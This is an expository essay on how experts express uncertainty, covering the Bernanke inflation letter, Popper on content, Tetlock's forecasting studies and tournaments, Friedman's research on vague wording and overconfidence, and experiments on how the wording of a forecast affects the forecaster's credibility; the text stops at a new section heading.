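Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, gave the best defence of the letter. "We warned of a risk," he wrote in *The Inflation Imputation* (RealClearMarkets, 2014), insisting that this is different from predicting inflation. Someone who believes an earthquake is ten times as likely as usual ought to say so, even though it will probably not happen and they will look foolish. If they couldn't warn of a risk without predicting it, they would have to keep quiet or claim more confidence than they have.

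In Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke* (2014), the economist David Glasner writes that he favoured the bond purchases because he too thought they could raise inflation. He notes that the announcements did at first raise investors' expectations of inflation. The low inflation that followed does not prove that the worry was foolish.

Asness still thought the signatories deserved some blame, though. They had plainly believed the risk was higher than other people did, and it had not come to pass, so he offered half an apology. Whether that was enough depends on the probability he had in mind. Suppose he had put serious inflation at 20 percent and the Fed had put it at 5 percent. The absence of inflation then had an 80 percent chance on his view and a 95 percent chance on the Fed's, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the Fed only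 slightly, by about 54 to 46. If Asness had meant 60 percent, the same person should favour the Fed by about 70 to 30, and half an apology would look rather small. Only Asness knows whether he had a figure in mind.

His earthquake example is more precise than the letter was. A seismologist who knows the normal rate could turn "ten times normal" into a probability and check it over enough regions and years. The letter's word "risk" covers any increase, however small. A reader commenting on Glasner's blog suggested that the Fed had indeed raised the probability of high inflation, "from almost-infinitesimal to still-almost-infinitesimal". Taylor told Bloomberg that everything listed in the letter had happened, including "the risk of inflation". He may have been literally correct, since a risk of inflation can exist even if inflation never arrives.

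### "Could" and "may"

Taken strictly, "could" and "may" rule out only impossibility. Tetlock gives the example of confidently forecasting that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. If they don't, he isn't wrong, because "may" also implies "may not". A forecaster who says "may" can therefore later claim a wider range of numbers than one who says "serious possibility". If the aliens attack, he can say he meant 99 percent, and if they don't, he can say he meant 1 percent. His score is 0.0001 in either case.

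Ordinary listeners take "could" to mean more than "possible." In Kucharski's quiz, the typical answer for "could happen" was 40 percent. A speaker who uses the phrase may therefore get the attention due to a 40 percent forecast and, when challenged, reply that he only said the event was possible, which commits him to no more than a probability above zero.

"Could" is still useful when people have assumed that something is impossible. A doctor who says that a disease could spread through the air tells people a great deal if they thought it could not, but nothing new if they already knew it did.

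### Safe claims and informative ones

Popper had a general account of why cautious wording costs so little. On his view, the more a statement forbids, the more it tells us about the world. Take the claims "it will rain on Tuesday" and "it will rain this week". Whenever the claim about Tuesday is true, the claim about the week is true as well, so the claim about the week is at least as probable. It also forbids less, since a wet Thursday would do. Logicians describe this by saying that the Tuesday claim entails the weekly one. In symbols, if $A$ entails $B$, then

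$$P(B) \ge P(A)$$

The survey *Engineering Semantic Communication* (2022) describes a simple way to measure what a sentence conveys, which is to take the probability that the sentence is false:

$$\text{content}(A) = 1 - P(A)$$

So $B$ has no more content than $A$. Probability and content "vary inversely", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, so a speaker can always make a claim safer by removing content from it.

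A town wants to know the chance that its river will overflow the levee in any given year. An engineer might tell the council that the risk is above zero, above 1 percent, or between 5 and 10 percent. Each of the first two claims follows from the more exact one after it. The second column shows how probable each claim might seem to a councillor who has not seen the river records. The figures are invented, but any sensible ones would come in the same order.

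| Claim about the yearly flood risk | Probability that the claim is true | Content | Scores open to the engineer if the river floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 99.9% | 0.001 | Anything from 0 to nearly 1 |
| Above 1% | 60% | 0.40 | 0 to 0.98 |
| Between 5% and 10% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.90 |

The last column gives the scores the engineer could claim by waiting for the outcome and then choosing a figure that fits his words. "Between 5 and 10 percent" limits him to a narrow range of scores, all of them bad if there is a flood this year. With "above zero" he could claim almost any score.

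This example involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The engineer estimates the probability of a flood at between 5 and 10 percent. The councillor's 15 percent is how likely she thinks it is that his estimate is right. After reading the records, she might become 90 percent sure that he is right, while the flood stays as unlikely as before. Popper insisted on a distinction of this kind, arguing that nobody can translate the claim that a hypothesis is "probable" into a statement about how often events occur. So "the risk is almost certainly above zero" expresses great confidence in a claim with hardly any content. A listener who catches only "risk" and "almost certainly" may think a flood is close to certain.

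Popper also pointed out that the ranking by entailment is less arbitrary than the numbers, because any numerical scale of content depends on some arbitrary choice, here the councillor's starting opinions. The 2022 survey gives another objection to the measure. One would expect the content of two independent sentences taken together to equal the sum of their separate contents, but under this formula it doesn't. A logarithmic version fixes this, and since it also rises as a claim becomes less probable, the engineer's three claims keep their order.

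Popper raised a harder objection to his own view, that strictly speaking a probability rules out no outcome. A fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row. Yet physicists test probabilities all the time, and he concluded that they do it by deciding to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. The council could adopt such a rule and reject any claim that gave the observed record less than a 1 percent chance. If floods in different years are independent, about 90 years without one would be enough to reject "between 5 and 10 percent". Rejecting "above 1 percent" would take about 460 years without a flood. "Above zero" could never be rejected, because some risk is always small enough to fit the record.

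The narrow claim is no better when the engineer has no grounds for it. If he has seen no more of the records than the councillor has, "between 5 and 10 percent" is a guess, and he would do better to give a wide range and admit why. Popper wanted scientific theories to be bold so that experiments could refute them, but a town deciding whether to raise its levee has less use for boldness. Still, "above zero" will turn out true whether or not the forecaster has looked at the river, so he deserves no credit for being right.

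### Tetlock's complaint about pundits

Tetlock (2015) thinks prominent commentators exploit this vagueness. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, he described their skill as seeming to take a bold position while committing to nothing. A pundit makes a dramatic statement that leads listeners to picture a catastrophe or triumph, but includes a qualifier that takes most of it back. The pundit leaves out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can check the forecast afterwards.

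He said it is "as though" pundits had learned a survival skill, but he did not accuse them of planning it. Among the Bernanke signatories, Holtz-Eakin came closest to admitting that the vagueness was deliberate, in his remark about numbers and dates. Vagueness can also be innocent, as it was among Kent's colleagues, and an economist may leave out a date because he doesn't know it.

Tetlock also conceded that vague pundits may be behaving sensibly. They live in a partly random world that will often surprise them, and they have to keep their credibility with a community that shares their beliefs. He allowed that vagueness may then be just "what a rational pundit would do", and he thought there was considerable truth in this defence. But the defence explains only how vagueness protects the pundit's career, and gives the audience no reason to rely on the forecast. In the forecasting tournaments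 that Tetlock ran, many people forecast the same events and were scored on the outcomes. Entrants could not protect themselves with vague wording, because each had to give an explicit probability for a well-defined outcome within a well-defined period.

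## What happened when experts had to give numbers

Tetlock was asking experts for explicit probabilities long before he ran tournaments. According to the Long Now Foundation's 2007 summary of one of his talks, he had concluded that partisans of every kind explain away their failures, and once he had tenure he started a project to track how accurate forecasts were. The project led to *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book on nearly twenty years of forecasts by 284 experts. According to *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio programme, the experts came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and he asked them about matters both inside and outside their own fields.

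### Three outcomes and ten points

Each question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives two examples. One asked whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position after the next election. The other asked whether growth in gross domestic product would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The outcomes covered every possibility and didn't overlap, so an expert could not say afterwards that something else had happened.

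Suppose an expert gives seven points to the government retaining its position, two to losing ground and one to gaining ground. If the government retains its position, her Brier score averaged over the three outcomes is about 0.05. If it gains ground, she scores about 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome an equal chance would score 0.22 whatever happened. Tetlock compared this strategy to a chimpanzee throwing darts.

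The Long Now Foundation counts 28,000 forecasts in the project, while WNYC counts more than 82,000. Three ratings for each question would probably explain the difference.

The experts in the book struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, even on their own subjects. They also struggled to beat a simple rule that forecasts that something will keep happening as often as it has in the past. This was true for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, calls "truly woeful". The book is often remembered as proof that experts do no better than the chimpanzee, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deny that it showed this and say reviewers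 exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

The simple rule did so well partly because people expect too much change. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and experts did so more than amateurs. An expert on a country can think of many ways its government might fall, and each of them sounds plausible.

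Tetlock's main finding, he told Knowledge at Wharton, was that the experts were overconfident (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). CXO Advisory adds that the experts who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident. A famous expert may therefore know as much as an obscure one and still score worse. If both are forecasting events with a 70 percent chance, and the famous one says 95 percent while the obscure one says 70, the famous one should expect a worse score, about 0.27 against 0.21. Tetlock blames the media, because a producer will usually choose someone who confidently forecasts a coup in Saudi Arabia over someone who expects little change. Fame may also make people more confident, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

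Style of thinking predicted the experts' accuracy better than any other trait. People who draw on many smaller ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast more accurately than people who apply one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs.

### What experts said when they were wrong

A forecast given as a number can be scored, but the forecaster can still argue about what the score means. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed gave the same few excuses. Some told him that the predicted event had almost happened, and others that only the timing was off and they would be proved right later. Very few said that their theory had been wrong.

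An example makes the excuses easier to follow. Suppose an expert said in 1992 that there was an 80 percent chance that Quebec would leave Canada by the end of 1997. Quebec held a referendum in October 1995, and the separatists lost by about one percentage point. The forecast scores 0.64.

The expert can say that separation almost happened. This is a fair defense of a single forecast, because the vote could easily have gone the other way. But near misses both help and hurt forecasters. A colleague who put separation at 20 percent scored 0.04, and she nearly scored 0.64. An expert who points to near misses when his forecasts fail and ignores them when they succeed will look better than he is. Tetlock and colleagues applied the excuse to everybody by rescoring a set of old forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The effect depended on which near miss they chose. The specialists' advantage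 over other forecasters grew when they pretended that Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb by 2022, but disappeared when they pretended that there had been a nuclear war.

Or he can say that only the timing was off. Keeping the 80 percent but dropping the deadline makes the forecast impossible to refute. The original number limits how long he can use this excuse, though. If the chance was 80 percent in the first five years and the risk continued at the same rate, it was 96 percent over ten years and more than 99 percent over fifteen. By 2007, then, the excuse could hold only if something with less than a 1 percent chance had happened. He could reasonably reply that the referendum had lowered the risk, but then he has changed his forecast and should give the new number.

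The 20 percent he had left over was supposed to cover everything that might prevent separation, including surprises such as the huge rally for Canadian unity in Montreal three days before the vote. Calling the rally unforeseeable therefore doesn't excuse the forecast either. If his 80 percent assumed that no such rally would happen, his forecast was conditional and he didn't state the condition.

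A probability should reflect how likely an event is, not how bad it would be. A federalist expert who overestimated the chance that his country would break up may confuse the two, saying that it was the right mistake to make because it is better to overrate a danger than to ignore it. People who warn of disasters find this argument attractive. But a government might sensibly prepare for a break-up at 20 percent, so nobody needed to say 80 to justify the preparations. If an expert admits that he raised the number to get attention, it wasn't his real forecast.

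He can also say that politics is unpredictable. Perhaps it is, but someone who believed that in 1992 should have given a probability closer to 50 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

Experts who give numbers can still make these arguments, but the arguments are easier to check. Their successes and failures are on record, so a reader can see whether they attribute both to luck or only the failures.

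### The Good Judgment tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years.

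More than 2,000 volunteers signed up in the first year. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American, and 83 percent were men. Each received $150 for the first year however well they did, so they competed for places on a public leaderboard. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could change their probabilities at any time.

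The project was also an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing others' forecasts, or to join an online team. They also gave some people about 45 minutes of training at the start of the year. The most effective version taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. At the end of the year the researchers put the 60 best performers, the top 2 percent, in five elite teams and called these forecasters superforecasters.

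The table gives average Brier scores for the second year. Mellers and colleagues, like Brier, use a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are halved to fit a scale from 0 to 1. Answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
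| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone did only a little better than chance at the start of a question. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last. Training and teamwork both helped, although training made no clear difference to teams at the beginning or end of a question. The benefits remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for how late people forecast and how often they updated, both of which could have improved accuracy by letting people use more news.

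Superforecasters, who had the best scores in the first year, did not fall back toward the average in the second, as they should have if those scores had been luck. So this kind of forecasting involves skill. But the researchers did not pick superforecasters at random, and they gave them excellent teammates. Superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. We can't tell from this comparison how much of their lead came from talent, how much from their teammates and how much from forecasting more often.

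As a group, the volunteers were mildly overconfident. Events they gave an 80 percent chance happened about 75 percent of the time, and events they gave a 95 percent chance happened about 85 percent of the time. Their worst mistakes came from being certain too early. When they gave an event a 100 percent chance in the first fifth of the time a question was open, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

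Mellers and colleagues asked forecasters whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, which was how often such incidents had happened in four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the end of the year approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues said the event could easily have turned out otherwise, but they still counted the score.

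Critics can object that the choice of questions flattered the forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most of the events lay more than a month and less than a year ahead. The organisers also picked questions for which a sensible answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent, so nobody could earn a good score by predicting near-certain events, and IARPA chose topics that mattered to people who make foreign policy. But this range excluded events with a chance of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, which is where many people would put a nuclear war or another great catastrophe. The need for a clear resolution excluded other questions too. A minister may care most about whether an alliance is weakening, but tournament questions can cover only signs of it, such as whether a member will miss its spending target by December. Forecasters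 can be excellent at judging these signs even if nobody knows how much the signs matter.

### What rounding costs

The tournament also produced the data for the most direct test of vague wording. Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters lose accuracy when they use words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions and replaced each number with the midpoint of a broader range, a method called coarsening. If a scale has only "low", "moderate" and "high", for example, every forecast above 67 percent becomes 83.3 percent. They then recalculated the Brier scores and measured by what percentage each had worsened. A score that rose from 0.160 to 0.200 was 25 percent worse.

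They tried four scales that resemble the ways American intelligence reports express uncertainty. The coarsest has two bins, like reports that say only "we assess" or "we believe", which tell the reader that something is more likely than not. The three-bin scale corresponds to "low", "moderate" and "high confidence". Confidence is supposed to mean how good the evidence is, but Friedman and colleagues argue that analysts often use it to mean probability. The other two scales have seven bins each, for words from "remote" to "almost certain". One has bins of equal width, and the other, the official 2015 version, has narrow bins at both ends. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average, with the result for the median question in brackets.

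| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained, alone | Trained, in groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven words, 2015 version | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven words, equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40% (10%) |
| Three confidence levels | 12% (7%) | 6% (4%) | 18% (11%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two bins ("we assess") | 31% (22%) | 15% (10%) | 49% (30%) | 562% (142%) |

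Better forecasters lost more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into bins. The enormous percentage losses for superforecasters can mislead, however, because their scores were close to zero to begin with, and lower scores are better. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, she scores 0.0004. With seven equal bins, her forecast becomes about 7 percent and scores 0.005, which is thirteen times worse but still very good. The difference matters if the event is a disaster, because going from 2 to 7 percent more than triples the expected toll.

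For most forecasters, though, using the official seven-word scale reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. The large losses came from vaguer language. An organisation that already uses seven well-defined words would gain little accuracy by switching to numbers unless it employs very good forecasters, but one that writes "we assess" or "high confidence" would gain a lot. The calculation understates the accuracy lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader knows the ranges and takes the midpoint. The surveys of "likely" and "possible" showed that readers don't do this, and phrases such as "serious possibility" have no defined range.

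Friedman and colleagues also looked for kinds of events where precision was pointless. They set aside the easy forecasts, which were those of at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent made in the last two weeks of a question. They divided the rest into three groups by how far ahead people were looking, and the result was broadly the same in each. Sorting the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics hardly helped to predict where precision would help. For each question, they also searched for the smallest number of bins that did not detectably worsen the typical forecast. The average was 6.1, and 42 percent of the questions needed more than seven.

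The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal had asked in a textbook what the difference is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, apart from gut feeling. The average superforecaster could make use of 11.3 bins, each about nine points wide, which is fine enough to tell the two apart. In the simplest of the paper's statistical models, an average forecaster outside the elite could use only about 3.6 bins, each almost thirty points wide. By that measure, Lowenthal's doubt was justified for most individuals. But the number of bins depends partly on how much data there is, because small losses in accuracy can be detected only over many forecasts. The number also rose with training and teamwork. It did not depend on education, skill with numbers or style of thinking, which weakens the case for excusing Kent's "poets" from giving percentages.

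Friedman and colleagues mention that nobody in the tournament had to use words, so their study simulated vagueness rather than observing it. The forecasters were volunteers, and their average forecast looked only 76 days ahead. Rounding did help in one case, which was moving the most extreme forecasts of people who were not superforecasters toward the middle. This slightly improved the typical score because they had said 0 and 100 percent too often. The improvement was larger under a scoring rule that penalizes false certainty more heavily.

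### Officials who were too sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) suggests that false certainty is a much bigger problem among people who advise governments. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries, at four staff colleges and defence schools in North America and Europe. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, which produced 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so Friedman could score them immediately. About 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts.

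When officials said there was a 90 percent chance that a statement was true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Statements they put at 95 percent were true 62 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent in the Good Judgment Project. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280. Answering 50 percent every time would have earned 0.25, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than that. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but overconfidence cost them whatever advantage this gave their scores. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

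They were also too ready to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance that Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent. This matters for warnings because people asked how likely a catastrophe is may give it a higher probability than people asked how likely we are to avoid it.

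Analysts sometimes worry that numbers make people overconfident, or make them seem more certain than they are. Friedman tested this by having some officials answer with the intelligence agencies' official words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. The officials were also overconfident when they used words, though the words made it harder to measure by how much.

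Vague wording would have made these officials more accurate by hiding their overconfidence. If an official says 95 percent and the true probability is nearer 62, his expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.34. Had he written "we assess", and had a reader taken it to mean 75 percent, the score would have been about 0.25. But vague wording isn't a good remedy, because neither the reader nor the official learns that the right figure is 62. Friedman found a better one when he had a random half of one group read about earlier officials' overconfidence, which took about two minutes. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. That was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent throughout, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Friedman could write the advice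 only because the earlier officials had given numbers, which he could score.

Friedman warns that the officials' quick survey answers reflect their intuitions. An analyst who spends a month on a report that colleagues check may do better. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence office and found them underconfident. Written assessments may be more cautious than first impressions, though this office, which covered the Middle East, may not be typical either. An expert answering a journalist on the spot is probably more like the officials in the survey.

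### Forecasts over decades

Almost all the tournament questions were about events within the next year, and the main questions in *Expert Political Judgment* covered at most the next five years. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further into the future, for specialists and generalists alike. Applying these results to events several decades away requires assuming that short-range skill carries over, and there is very little evidence about whether it does.

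The available evidence on long-range forecasts comes from a side project of Tetlock's. In 1988 and 1997 he asked some of his experts about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, such as which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and, in 1997, which borders would change. When the last 25-year questions closed in 2022, specialists had beaten generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes of borders. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. So specialist knowledge can help with long-range forecasts on some subjects, and doing well over five years is a hint that it might.

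Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak. They had few forecasters, defined expertise crudely, used a flawed probability scale and gave people little time to think. They also chose subjects that change slowly, such as borders and nuclear arsenals, to give forecasters a chance of doing well, and asked only about events that happen in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They excluded events with rates close to zero because forecasters could have appeared accurate just by predicting that nothing would happen. A catastrophe that has never occurred falls outside that range, so the results don't show whether experts can sensibly estimate its probability.

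They also describe a mistake that becomes serious over long periods. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.01)^T$$

A 1 percent yearly risk of war comes to 63.4 percent over a century. People get this wrong by adding up the yearly risks, which gives 100 percent, or averaging them, which gives 1 percent. They also tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. An expert who says "1 percent" without naming a period may mean a risk that is almost negligible or, if the figure is yearly, one that is more likely than not to bring a war within a lifetime.

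In 1997 Tetlock asked for forecasts of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years as well, and the hundred-year forecasts can be scored in 2097. He and others later organised tournaments on extinction risk, which also included questions about dates far beyond most participants' careers.

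## Whether vague wording protects a speaker's reputation

The experts in Tetlock's studies had agreed to give numbers and be scored on them. Most professional forecasters have not, and many believe that numbers would hurt their reputations. *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007) describes intelligence analysts' fear that if they give an attack a 5 percent chance and it happens, people will blame them more readily than if they had used only words. Kent similarly suspected that his colleagues chose certain phrases to escape responsibility for their judgments.

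Vague wording could plausibly protect a forecaster's reputation by letting him choose a flattering reading afterwards, but only if his audience accepts that reading. Psychologists have tested how audiences react by asking people who know the outcome to rate the forecaster.

### When an unlikely event happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, had 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava from an erupting volcano would travel 3.5 kilometres. One group read that this was "unlikely", another that it had a "20% likelihood", and two more read both, one with the word first and one with the number first. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how much they trusted her, and the average of the two ratings was her credibility score. They then learned that the lava had gone past 3.5 kilometres and rated her again.

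She lost credibility in all four groups, most when she had written "unlikely" and least when she had written "20% likelihood". She also lost clearly more with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. Participants rated the purely verbal forecast the least correct of the four, although "unlikely" usually means about 20 percent and the outcome was the same in every group. The wording accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in lost credibility and about 22 percent of the variation in the correctness ratings, and other differences between participants accounted for the rest.

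A second experiment, in which 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire, gave the same result. This time some of them saw a range, "10–30% likelihood", and the speaker's reputation held up as well as it did with "20%". A third experiment, with 246 people, found no clear difference between "20%", a narrow range and a wide range. In these experiments, the vague word hurt the speaker's reputation instead of protecting it.

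Mock intelligence forecasts gave a somewhat different result for ranges. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) found that people looking back on a forecast tended to blame its source less, and to find it more credible, if it had given a range instead of a single figure. The subject may explain the difference, since these forecasts were about terrorism and not natural hazards. Either way, a range is a safer kind of vagueness for the reader than "unlikely", because the forecaster has set its limits beforehand.

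It is less clear that the lost credibility changes what people do. In the volcano experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate a city three kilometres away, once before learning the outcome and again after reading that two years had passed and the volcanologist had made the same forecast. They leaned more towards evacuation the second time, but the wording of the forecast did not affect the size of the shift. Many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry, a choice made easier by not having to pay for the evacuation. In the flood and fire experiments, people offered more for home insurance after the disaster, and the increase was no larger or smaller with verbal forecasts than with numerical ones.

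### When it does not happen

In those experiments, the less likely outcome always occurred. But most events correctly called "unlikely" don't happen, and those cases also affect a forecaster's reputation. A second research team therefore tested both outcomes. They asked 258 people to imagine a financial adviser telling them that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants imagined following the advice and learned whether the stock had gone up or down. They then rated how accurate the adviser had been, how much credit or blame he deserved, and how much they would trust him in future. The team repeated the experiment with 601 people, using 25% and 75% instead.

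The table gives the difference between words and numbers as $d$, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers conventionally call a $d$ of 0.8 large.

| Forecast | What the stock did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance | Rose (forecast looks wrong) | Numbers better, 0.96 | Numbers better, 0.80 |
| Low chance | Fell (forecast looks right) | Words better, 0.80 | Words better, 0.46 |
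| High chance | Rose or fell | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Numbers therefore don't have a general advantage. They reduce the blame when a low-probability forecast looks wrong, but they also reduce the credit when it looks right. The team attributes this to directionality. "Unlikely to rise" points towards the stock not rising, so a client hears advice not to buy. "A 20% chance of rising" is more ambiguous because it draws attention to the possible rise. The adviser who said "unlikely" therefore seems to have given clear advice, and gets more blame if the stock rises and more credit if it doesn't. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both suggest buying, so the choice between them makes little difference.

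The second experiment tested this explanation by asking participants, before they knew the outcome, how clearly the forecast had conveyed a probability and how clearly it had conveyed a recommendation. Those who had read a verbal forecast found the recommendation clearer than the probability, and those who had read a numerical one found the reverse. Participants' credibility ratings depended heavily on whether a recommendation they had found clear turned out well. Once the team controlled for this, the forecast's error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, explained almost none of the differences in credibility.

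The team also checked whether readers punished "unlikely" more because they took it to mean a much smaller chance than 25 percent, but when asked for a number, these readers gave an average of 48 percent. That is far above the word's usual meaning, and the team wasn't sure why.

The balance between the two effects depends on how often the forecaster is right. Suppose a well-calibrated adviser uses "unlikely" only for events with a 20 percent chance. On average, four out of five such events won't happen. Using the first experiment's figures, words gain him 0.80 in credibility four times and lose him 0.96 once, an average gain of about 0.45 per forecast. Using the second experiment's figures, with a 25 percent chance, the average gain is only about 0.15. This arithmetic is crude because it assumes that credibility adds up from one forecast to the next. One flood may well hurt a forecaster's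 credibility more than four floods that don't happen help it, since the latter get little attention. Still, the arithmetic qualifies the advice Jenkins and colleagues drew from their results, which was to use numbers for unlikely events wherever possible. Numbers protect a forecaster's reputation when an unlikely event happens, but she gets less credit when it doesn't.

Some hedges may protect a speaker better than "unlikely" does. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris gave 436 people flood forecasts that used less common phrases and again turned out wrong. When a flood described as probable didn't reach the stated distance, an expert who had said there was a "good chance" lost more credibility than one who had said it was "not entirely definite". The second phrase sounds evasive, but it suggests the flood may not arrive. Part of the gap may simply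 be because "good chance" was a slightly stronger forecast. In pilot studies, people took it to mean about 80 percent and "not entirely definite" to mean about 70. When a flood described as improbable did come, readers thought "doubtful" was less correct than "small chance", but the expert lost about as much credibility with either phrase.

By the same reasoning, "a serious possibility" should affect a speaker's reputation in the same way as "a good chance". It stresses that the event could happen, so the speaker should look wise if it does and alarmist if it doesn't, even if they privately meant 20 percent.

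### Critics can choose the reading too

The participants in these experiments had no stake in the volcano or the stock. Real forecasters often have opponents, who can reinterpret a vague phrase as freely as the forecaster can. For this reason, Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, thinks the usual belief that vague wording protects forecasters from blame may be "exactly backward". He combined experiments with a review of episodes later regarded as intelligence failures, and concluded that analysts who leave their judgments vague give critics a chance to make those judgments look worse than they were.

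The Bay of Pigs invasion fits his argument. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success, by which they meant about 30 percent, and its supporters quoted the phrase in their briefing papers. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had understood that it should succeed. When it failed, President Kennedy complained to an aide that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". If they had written "30 percent", their forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.09, and they would have had a document proving that they had warned him. Robert Kennedy's memory of the 1962 Cuba estimate is a similar case.

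Listeners don't always welcome numerical estimates, though. In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 percent, the agency's deputy director said about 60, and teams assigned to be sceptical went as low as 30 or 40. Obama said at the time that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". The numbers had exposed a disagreement that an agreed phrase would have hidden, as "serious possibility" had hidden one in 1951. Because bin Laden was there, the case doesn't show who would have been blamed if he hadn't been.

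Heard (2019), a CIA officer who reviewed *War and Chance* under a pen name, states its historical finding more cautiously than Friedman does. On his reading, officials who failed to deal seriously with uncertainty were blamed as often as officials who were specific. That would make vagueness unreliable protection, but it wouldn't make numbers any safer. Heard also objects that policymakers remember their own history flatteringly, so a president's complaints about his advisers are weak evidence of what the advisers did wrong. This objection applies to Kennedy's complaint about the nodding Chiefs. Studies of famous failures also leave out vague estimates that failed without anybody noticing, which is where any protection from vagueness would be found.

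The experiments and the history may be consistent if whoever interprets a vague phrase can decide whether the speaker was right. The economists and investors who warned Ben Bernanke about inflation could defend their wording to sympathetic readers for years. The Joint Chiefs had to answer to a president who needed someone else to blame. Vagueness probably helps a speaker whose audience is mostly friendly, but not one who expects a hostile inquiry.

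Friedman doesn't think that most analysts are vague to protect themselves. After talking to hundreds of practitioners, he had the impression that this motive is found mostly among senior officials and pundits. He also points out that fear of blame needn't be selfish, because an analyst who unfairly loses people's trust also loses the ability to warn them.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

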